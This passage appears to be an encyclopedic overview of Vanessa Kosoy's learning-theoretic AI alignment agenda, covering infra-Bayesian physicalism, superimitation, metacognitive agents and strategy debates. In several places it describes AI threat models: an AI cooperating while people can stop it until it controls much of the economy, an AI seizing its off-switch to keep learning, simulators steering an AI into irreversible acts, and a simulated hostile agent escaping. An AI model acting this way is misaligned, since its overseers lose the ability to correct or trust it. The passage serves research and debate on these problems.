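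David Matolcsi objected strongly to this reasoning and argued that the problem goes beyond physicalism. The argument needs only one moral assumption, that torturing n perfect copies of a person in exactly the same way is less than n times as bad as torturing one. Suppose an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, such as the insides of quarks. It therefore assumes that quarks already contain a vast number of copies of this torture, so one more makes things almost no worse. Ice cream is good, so the agent assumes that the quarks contain none, which means it still values the child's ice cream fully and accepts the deal.

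Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything at all to be happening unseen. That seems right, and it narrows the objection, since an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent could hypothesize that quarks contain no people. The original physicalist theory rules out such a hypothesis because its transform always allows more computations to be running. Kosoy conjectured that this feature matters for learning but did not know whether it was necessary.

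### Removing monotonicity

In 2023, Kosoy sketched an alternative called a "transcartesian" agent, an AI that gives the special place in the universe to its user instead of itself. This might avoid monotonicity, but it gives up the aim of a theory in which nobody has a special place. Kosoy described the idea as very early-stage.

A later edit to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports a "seemingly satisfactory solution". In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published a version of the theory without monotonicity, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, and credited Kosoy with all the mathematics. This version replaces the original transform with a "conservative" one that, roughly, keeps only the possibilities in which the fewest computations run. Under "ignore", the program is now definitely not running. The worst loss from a bad program falls from 10 to 0, so the agent has a reason to prefer a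 universe that doesn't run it. Ogren proves that the conservative transform can produce any consistent belief about which computations run, including the belief that some do not.

It loses the guarantee that more information only narrows the possibilities. Ogren's counterexample works just like the lamp that is always off. While the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the program is certainly not running. If the agent then becomes sure that the output is 0, the transform implies that the program is certainly running, although the lamp hasn't changed.

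Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 and rejected it for this reason, expecting it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Whether it does is still unknown, because there are no regret bounds for either version. The repair gives the agent more humane goals, but it may have removed a property needed to prove that the agent can learn. Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the theory now that monotonicity is resolved.

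### Physicalist superimitation

In 2022 Kosoy used the theory to propose an AI alignment method called PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". Kosoy renamed it physicalist superimitation in 2023 and later computational superimitation. A superimitator works out what a person is trying to achieve and pursues it much more effectively than the person does, whereas an ordinary imitator copies the person's actions.

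| Step | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detect agents | Bridge transform and a measure of agency | Both have definitions; their combination is a sketch |
| Identify the user | Causal closeness to the AI | Sketch |
| Infer the user's goals | Measure of agency | Original uniqueness conjecture is false |
| Choose a policy | Highest expected utility for the user | Informal specification, no algorithm |

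The AI goes through the first three steps separately for each hypothesis about the universe. The bridge transform gives it the computations that the universe runs, and it then has to decide which of these are agents. For this Kosoy proposed the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

g(π) = max over U, M of [ min { K(π′) : π′ does at least as well as π } − K(U, M) ]

Here π is the policy under examination, U is a possible goal for it, and M determines a possible prior. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. The first term is the complexity of the simplest policy that would achieve U at least as well as π does under that prior. The second is the description length of the goal and the prior. A policy scores highly if it achieves a simple goal so well that no simple policy could match it.

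Suppose a chess program takes a million bits to describe and no shorter program plays as well. If the goal of winning at chess, together with a prior, takes 10,000 bits to describe, then interpreting the program as pursuing that goal scores 990,000. Another interpretation is that the program's goal is to make exactly the moves it makes. The program achieves that goal perfectly, but describing the goal takes about a million bits, as many as the program itself, so the score is around zero. A rock also scores about zero, because a very short program can do nothing, as a rock does.

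This is Kosoy's answer to the argument by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal an agent's goals. It rules out the most contrived goals, but it doesn't show that only one goal remains. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is perfectly optimal for two goals, those goals must be equivalent in a certain local sense. When a reader questioned this, Kosoy agreed in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the conjecture was false as stated. Changing a goal only in futures that follow an action the agent never takes can leave the same policy optimal for both versions. Kosoy listed possible fixes, and some are badly needed, because a superimitator will have to choose among futures that its user's own actions never led to.

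Superimitation also faces a problem, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges. An agent's goal is probably clear only if the agent pursues it almost perfectly, which leaves little room for improvement. If the agent is far from perfect, errors in the inferred goal could cancel out the benefit of pursuing it better. Kosoy suggests giving the imitator more computing power than the original agent, so that it can do better even when the original makes the best use of its own computing power.

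### Finding the user

A universe may contain many agents, and the AI should serve only one of them (Kosoy leaves groups of users for later). PreDCA began with "precursors", the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. These include the person who switched it on, but also a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. Kosoy first considered narrowing them down by giving the AI a model of human cognition, but later decided the model was unnecessary.

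The 2023 version identifies the user by cause and effect. One agent affects another if changing the first one's action would change what the second observes. If the AI starts up in a room with its user, who reads its output on a screen while it watches through a camera, each affects the other quickly and directly, and nobody else has so tight a loop with the AI. The AI takes its user to be the agent within a set threshold of closeness, and discards any hypothesis that contains no such agent or more than one. Somebody would have to set the threshold carefully and make sure that nothing else in the room counts as an agent. Kosoy compares the danger to the film *The Fly*, in which a scientist fails to notice an insect in the machine.

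The AI then infers the user's goals from what the user was like before the AI began to influence them, so it has no incentive to change the user into someone easier to please. A reader of Soto's explanation of PreDCA asked what would happen if someone had destroyed or faked the evidence about the past. Soto answered that a capable enough AI would find traces of the tampering. The reader agreed but asked whether anyone could prove that there would be enough traces, which nobody has done.

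Finally, the AI chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across its hypotheses, using the goals of whoever the user is in each one. Kosoy also suggests a variant in which the possible users bargain with one another.

### Simulations and the agreement conjecture

Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it roughly maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. The AI may have far more evidence than the user, but it should interpret that evidence as the user would. An AI with the right goals can therefore still be misaligned if it interprets evidence differently, as in an attack described by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

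Suppose beings in another universe want to influence ours, so they run many simulations of what an AI here would observe. The AI cannot tell from its observations whether it is in the real world or a simulation, so it compares how simple the two hypotheses are. For an agent like AIXI, a real-world hypothesis must include a complicated rule for getting from the laws of physics to the input from the agent's camera. The simulators can feed that input to the AI directly, which makes the simulation hypothesis simpler. The AI may become almost certain that it is in a simulation and do something irreversible to please the simulators. The simulators don't have to exist, as long as the AI can work out what they would want.

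A physicalist agent needs no such rule, so the simulation loses much of its advantage in simplicity. As a further defence, Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will reach similar beliefs (the physicalist agreement conjecture). The AI watches its user closely, so anyone who simulates the AI's surroundings must simulate the user too. A physicalist user would expect to be in that simulation for the same reasons as the AI. If the conjecture is true, the AI could still believe that it is in a simulation, but only when its user, reasoning well from the same evidence, would believe it too.

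Kosoy has not proved the conjecture. It applies only if people are physicalist agents, or close to it, and Kosoy considers that unclear. The user's prior must also be similar to the AI's. Any difference between the two priors would fade with enough evidence, but in a world with traps the AI may have to act before that happens.

Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, doubted the defence would hold, because simulators might make tiny changes to the simulated world that slow the user's responses, so that someone else has the tightest loop with the AI. Kosoy answered that the simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including the user's reactions to it, and that a slightly slower user would still be within the threshold. She was more worried about a crude simulation of the user, good enough to fool the AI but too coarse to count as an agent. The theory might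 then need a definition of a "coarse-grained" agent, which nobody has worked out.

Soto also argued that the bridge transform doesn't really find which computations are running. Suppose one program looks for a contradiction in a mathematical theory and another looks for a proof that there is none. If one succeeds, the other must fail, so a universe that runs only the first also contains information about the second, and the transform may count both as running. Soto then imagined a program that simulates a person who gets an electric shock, and screams, if a contradiction turns up, and asked whether running only the search for a contradiction would mean that this person exists. Kosoy said no, because simulating a person involves many computations besides the one that determines whether they scream, and that search carries no information about the rest. Soto accepted this. The reply addresses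 the most morally important case, but the transform still tracks what the universe has information about, which is slightly different from what it runs.

A reader of Soto's explanation raised a more basic problem. No real AI could examine every possible policy, so it would have to use some shortcut to search for a good one, and that search might produce a process with its own goals. Soto agreed that the proposal seemed to rule this out only if the search were perfect. Soto had a similar worry about hypotheses, since the AI would have to search an enormous space of them and any dangerous ones would have to be removed.

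Kosoy replied that a large number of possible attacks doesn't make a defence impossible, as cryptography shows, and hoped to turn the informal arguments into a theorem. Researchers would then need an algorithm with the right guarantees, which they could get by modifying deep learning once they know what it already guarantees, or by inventing a different algorithm. Until they have one, physicalist superimitation describes what an aligned AI should aim for but not how to build it.

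## The shortform feed and the debate over the programme

Many of Kosoy's ideas first appeared as short notes in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a feed started on LessWrong in October 2019. It mixes proof sketches, conjectures and proposed definitions with remarks on AI strategy, moral philosophy and how to write for people who skim. Readers comment under the entries, and Kosoy sometimes adds corrections later.

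In one entry, Kosoy discusses whether behaviour alone can reveal that something has goals and gives an early form of ADAM, the measure of agency in physicalist superimitation. She first thought the measure had to count computing time as well as description length, but later added a note correcting this.

Collaborators have taken up other sketches. Ogren's 2025 post on removing the monotonicity principle grew out of one. Kosoy's review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, written around the start of 2025, mentions another, which led Gergely Szűcs to work on a theory of hidden rewards.

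Some entries contain arguments that have not yet been proved. In one, Kosoy argues that selection pressure in a complicated world should produce agents that learn. The argument concerns a computable policy that is optimal in the long run in an environment that no program can generate. If the policy were optimal in no other environment, then "the environment in which this policy is optimal" would be a finite description of that environment, which should not have one. The policy must therefore be optimal in infinitely many environments, which makes it a learning algorithm for all of them.

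The sketch has a gap because a finite description does not always yield a program. Kosoy expects that a rigorous proof will need a specific regret bound instead of the long-run limit. The conclusion could also be trivial, since the environments might differ only in details that never affect the reward.

### Metacognitive agents

A metacognitive agent acts in the world and can also run programs and learn from their outputs. Kosoy first called the idea Turing reinforcement learning, because the agent can use a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* dropped that name in 2023 on the grounds that "reinforcement learning" suggests a world without traps.

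The idea mainly addresses the problem of traps. An agent can't learn about cliffs by jumping off them, so it has to plan from its prior, and finding even an approximately Bayes-optimal plan is NP-hard. But running a program rarely does permanent harm, so the agent can experiment on programs as freely as the bird experiments with its levers, then use what it learns to plan in a world where experiments are dangerous.

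An early entry explains how thinking could replace observation. Suppose a door's code changes every minute according to a short formula that takes an hour to calculate. The agent can learn the formula from a few codes because it is so short, but can never calculate the current code in time. A much longer program produces the same codes in a second, but its length means that learning it from the door alone would take a huge number of observations. The agent can instead run both programs in its spare time, learn that their outputs always match, and use the fast one to open the door.

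To deal with traps, the agent investigates its own prior in the same way. In Kosoy's toy model, it can calculate how likely each observation is after any sequence of events, but it can't find the best plan directly. It runs many of these calculations, looks for a simpler model that summarises them, and plans with that model. The simpler model might include a short rule for recognising safe actions. Kosoy wants an "opportunistic" guarantee that the agent can exploit a useful shortcut of this kind whenever its current beliefs allow one.

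The agent might also learn to learn better, since some hypotheses about programs imply that others are more likely. Kosoy's entry on this form of self-improvement gives a formal definition but no algorithm.

MIRI had already studied how to form beliefs about computations that nobody has finished. Its best-known method, logical induction, produces beliefs that become reliable in the long run. Kosoy objects that there is no useful bound on how long this takes, and that the method's guarantees concern beliefs, not how well an agent achieves its goals.

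Metacognitive agents do not yet have the guarantees Kosoy wants either. NP-hardness makes a fast method for every prior very unlikely, so a theorem would have to assume that a shortcut exists. Kosoy also needs a class of hypotheses about programs that is rich enough to be useful and simple enough to learn quickly. Running a program can cause harm, since it might exploit a hardware flaw, and Kosoy suggests partly randomising the code to reduce this risk. In the review from around the start of 2025, Kosoy called the framework increasingly important but said an in-depth analysis was still pending.

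### The imitation plateau

In a 2020 entry, Kosoy suggested that AI might reach roughly human level and then stall, because learning to imitate a person may be much easier than learning to act well in the world. With enough computing power, a learner's hypothesis class could contain an accurate model of a human mind, though not of the whole universe. An algorithm that works only when its class contains the truth could therefore learn to copy human reasoning. The AI could then cope, as humans do, with a world that nobody can model exactly, even though its own algorithm lacks that ability.

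Such an AI could run faster than a person and always imitate someone on a good day, but it would be hard to improve it much further. Kosoy imagined a period of widespread automation lasting until researchers found the missing algorithms. One commenter expected the period to be short, because the imitators could write better training data for their successors and speed up AI research. Kosoy agreed that it might be. But imitating a competent AI researcher might take data much scarcer than data on ordinary work, and long projects might need more of it than short tasks.

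Kosoy described another weakness of imitation in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023). Training a language model only to imitate text rewards matching a writer's spelling as much as getting the facts right, and the model may even learn to repeat common mistakes. Developers were already using reinforcement learning to turn imitators into stronger agents, and Kosoy warned that this loses whatever safety came from simulating a human.

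Reinforcement learning can now shape a model's reasoning as well as its answers. To reduce regret, *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) divides the reasoning into segments and rewards progress, meaning how much each segment improves the model's best guess at the answer. The paper compares each segment to pulling one arm of a multi-armed bandit.

The leading systems of 2026 combine imitation with reinforcement learning, and they have surpassed the best human experts on some mathematical problems. This is evidence against a long pause at human level, because developers got past that level in some fields without a general theory of agents. It does not refute the 2020 entry, which was about what imitation could do without the missing ingredients.

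### Commitments for a project that acts alone

In an April 2024 entry, Kosoy asked what a project should promise if it can build an aligned superintelligence but can't organise a multinational effort. MIRI researchers had discussed a "pivotal act", a drastic step to prevent others from building dangerous AI, such as melting all the world's graphics processors. Kosoy agreed with critics, including Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, that such plans look hostile and could provoke others to strike first.

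The most important commitment in Kosoy's alternative is that nobody should predictably regret having supported the project or having failed to oppose it. The rest are more tentative:

- On Earth, the project would obey international law, and local law where it is consistent with international law. It could break the law only as far as necessary to prevent a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war, or perhaps to offer exile to prisoners who face execution or serious mistreatment.
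- It would build space colonies, invite most people to move there, and compensate any economy that emigration harmed.
- It would stay out of international conflicts unless it had to prevent massive violations of international law and human rights.
- It would use superhuman persuasion only to argue for valid conclusions with valid arguments, and never against the listener's interests.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the point of a pivotal act is to find something useful that the least advanced possible AI could do, so the idea makes little sense for a project that already has an aligned superintelligence. Kosoy answered that MIRI's approach assumes a restricted AI is easier to align. Kosoy thinks a full superintelligence may be easier to align, because it could learn its user's values through something like physicalist superimitation.

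The commenter faul_sname asked what evidence could show in advance that a single project could take control in this way. Kosoy considered the evidence far from conclusive but said that the project would only have to know that its AI was aligned. It would know this from a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions had been confirmed by experiments. The plan therefore depends on a theory that the agenda has not yet produced. It also lets the project itself judge when a catastrophe justifies breaking the law.

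faul_sname pointed out, too, that the main commitment did not forbid the project from punishing people who failed to help. If there were two rival projects, a bystander would not know which one to appease. Kosoy agreed that the project should explicitly rule out threats.

In a later entry, Kosoy makes a similar personal promise. If a future superintelligence is at least partly aligned with Kosoy, it will fairly compensate any human or AI who helped bring about outcomes favourable to Kosoy and whose interests it does not already represent. When a reader asked whether it would punish those who got in the way, Kosoy replied that the promise did not imply this. Kosoy reserved the right to retaliate against hostile actions, but said that campaigning for a pause in AI development was not one.

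### The strategic case

*AI Alignment Metastrategy* (Kosoy, 2023) explains how Kosoy thinks the field should proceed. Under the "conservative" plan, which Kosoy prefers, other work on AI capabilities stops as far as possible. Researchers develop the theory until they can propose alignment methods with high confidence, and they postpone results that would make AI more powerful for as long as they can. They then run tests that should do little harm even if the theory is wrong, and return to the theory whenever a test fails. Eventually they deploy an AI that can defend people against unaligned AI.

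Kosoy contrasts this with the "incrementalist" plan of the more safety-conscious AI companies, which is to find a more capable design, align it, check the result and move on to the next. One objection is that knowledge of a new capability can leak before anyone has aligned it, letting careless developers build on it. Theoretical results can also leak, but turning them into a dangerous AI usually takes further work.

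Checking alignment is also difficult. An AI with bad goals might cooperate as long as people could stop it, and so remain a profitable product until it controlled much of the economy. Tools for inspecting its reasoning might help, but Kosoy doubts that, without a theory or some other reliable measure, anyone could tell whether they worked.

Kosoy also expects sudden advances that make existing alignment methods useless. Christiano expects AI to improve smoothly, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, expects large jumps. In the *Critical review*, Kosoy finds jumps fairly plausible because humans seemed to have several important learning abilities that the AI of 2023 lacked, and each would probably take a qualitative advance. For the same reason, Kosoy expected powerful AI later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky did, which would leave more time for theory.

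Self-improvement could make progress still less predictable. Christiano had modelled it with the equation dx/dt = x², whose solution rises smoothly but becomes infinite at a finite time. Kosoy suggested that an AI designed specifically for self-improvement might follow a separate curve of the same type and overtake the old one. For example, with *t* in years:

Old approach: x = 1/(30 − t)

New approach: x = 1/(4(12 − t))

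The new approach starts out worse and catches up in year 6. Capability then begins to grow four times as fast, though it doesn't jump, and the explosion is 6 years away instead of 24.

Yudkowsky objected to Kosoy's account of his position. He does not expect a clever theory to solve alignment, and thinks humanity should stop and make people more intelligent first. Kosoy thinks making adults substantially more intelligent is harder than aligning AI, and fears that changes to the brain might alter people's values in ways that are hard to detect.

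The conservative plan depends on the success of the learning-theoretic agenda, but Kosoy's criticisms of the incrementalist plan do not. The conservative plan also needs other developers to stop, or at least be slow. Kosoy writes in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* that a competent civilisation would clearly choose this plan, but concedes that this does not prove it is the best choice for ours.

### Byrnes and the danger inside learning

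In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes tried to work out why his research looked so different from Kosoy's. He starts with an algorithm that might become powerful, such as the one in the human brain, and asks how to make it safe, whereas Kosoy starts with a property that would make an AI safe and looks for algorithms that provably have it.

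Byrnes's main example of such a property is the Hippocratic principle, which Kosoy had posted in the feed that March. An AI satisfies it if, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, the AI does not make things worse than if the user had carried on alone. Kosoy sketched a method in which the AI and the user share a keyboard, and the user regularly reports how likely the project is to succeed or fail, and when. The AI learns what the user might do over the next hour, samples a few possibilities, and carries out the one that should lead to the most hopeful report.

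A hopeful report could come from a user whom the AI has misled. But if the user has at most a 1% chance of doing something disastrous in the next hour, choosing the best of five samples raises that chance to at most 5%. Otherwise, the AI probably does better than the user would have. It takes over only when the expected gain outweighs the risk, and then repeats the calculation for the next hour. Short steps matter because someone with a hard task may expect to fail eventually but seldom expects to fail within the hour.

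If a theorem shows that an AI does well by such a standard, the AI won't seize its own off-switch, because that would count as doing badly. Byrnes found this argument suspiciously easy. To judge where a user's original idea will lead, the AI must be able to come up with such ideas itself. Byrnes thinks this requires trial and error among thoughts, including subgoals, plans and lessons about which kinds of thinking work. An AI that thinks this way might seize its off-switch to keep learning. Proving the regret bound would then require first solving the problem that the bound was meant to rule out.

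Kosoy agreed that an AI would have to learn which thoughts are useful, and said that Turing reinforcement learning was an attempt to formalise this. Kosoy denied assuming a particular type of algorithm, arguing that any reasonable reinforcement learner must satisfy some regret bound. A hidden goal would appear in the theory as a dangerous hypothesis in the prior. In response to the objection that the proof was too easy, Kosoy again pointed to cryptography, where a proof covers attacks nobody has listed but takes a lot of work.

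Kosoy's answer makes it plausible that the theory can describe the systems that worry Byrnes, but does not show that they would be safe. A metacognitive agent relies on most computations being harmless, and Byrnes is concerned that thinking itself can be dangerous. Kosoy accepts part of this point in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, writing that an agent certain that its computations have no side effects might simulate a hostile agent that then escapes.

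### Time and people

The 2023 overview said that most of the work still lay ahead, and ended with "See you all in 2028!" and a footnote reading "I hope...". When LessWrong users reviewed the posts of 2023 about a year later, they disagreed over whether such theory could matter soon enough. Matolcsi had questioned what infra-Bayesian guarantees add to existing mathematics, but the reviewers were more concerned with how the agenda compared with other ways of reducing risk.

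One reviewer called the agenda underrated. The reviewer argued that people talk about automating alignment research but few think hard about what the automated researchers should do, and that solving Kosoy's problems might be one of their main tasks. Another reader thought future AI would be surprisingly well suited to the agenda but still preferred other approaches that rely on automated research. A third wanted researchers to combine the agenda with practical methods such as AI control, which aims to prevent even an unaligned AI from doing serious harm.

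AI systems that do research mathematics could greatly speed up the search for proofs, but they don't remove the need to choose the right definitions. A proof about an "aligned" agent is only useful if the definition of "aligned" matches what people want.

Kosoy's own review described progress in several areas. Hanna Gabor, a student in the MATS mentoring programme, had written about "infra-Bayesian haggling", which Kosoy considered the most promising approach to systems with several agents. Ali Cataltepe, another MATS student, had found a way to account for computing time in string machines, Kosoy's proposed language for describing programs and environments. Two projects then under way became the 2025 papers on regret bounds and ambiguous online learning. But Kosoy said one central problem was still very much open: finding a language that can describe a complicated world and still allow fast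 planning.

The main bottleneck was a shortage of competent researchers. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that adding people to an alignment programme does little to speed it up. Kosoy disagreed because the agenda has many well-defined problems that people can work on in parallel.

Kosoy has since put more effort into finding and training researchers. In February 2025, Kosoy asked who might be interested in a mentorship programme. In January 2026, Kosoy invited applications for mentorship through PIBBSS, an organisation that runs AI safety fellowships. Kosoy's lectures on statistical learning theory, which Szűcs and Alex Flint helped organise, appeared online in October 2025 with homework for people who want to do this kind of research.
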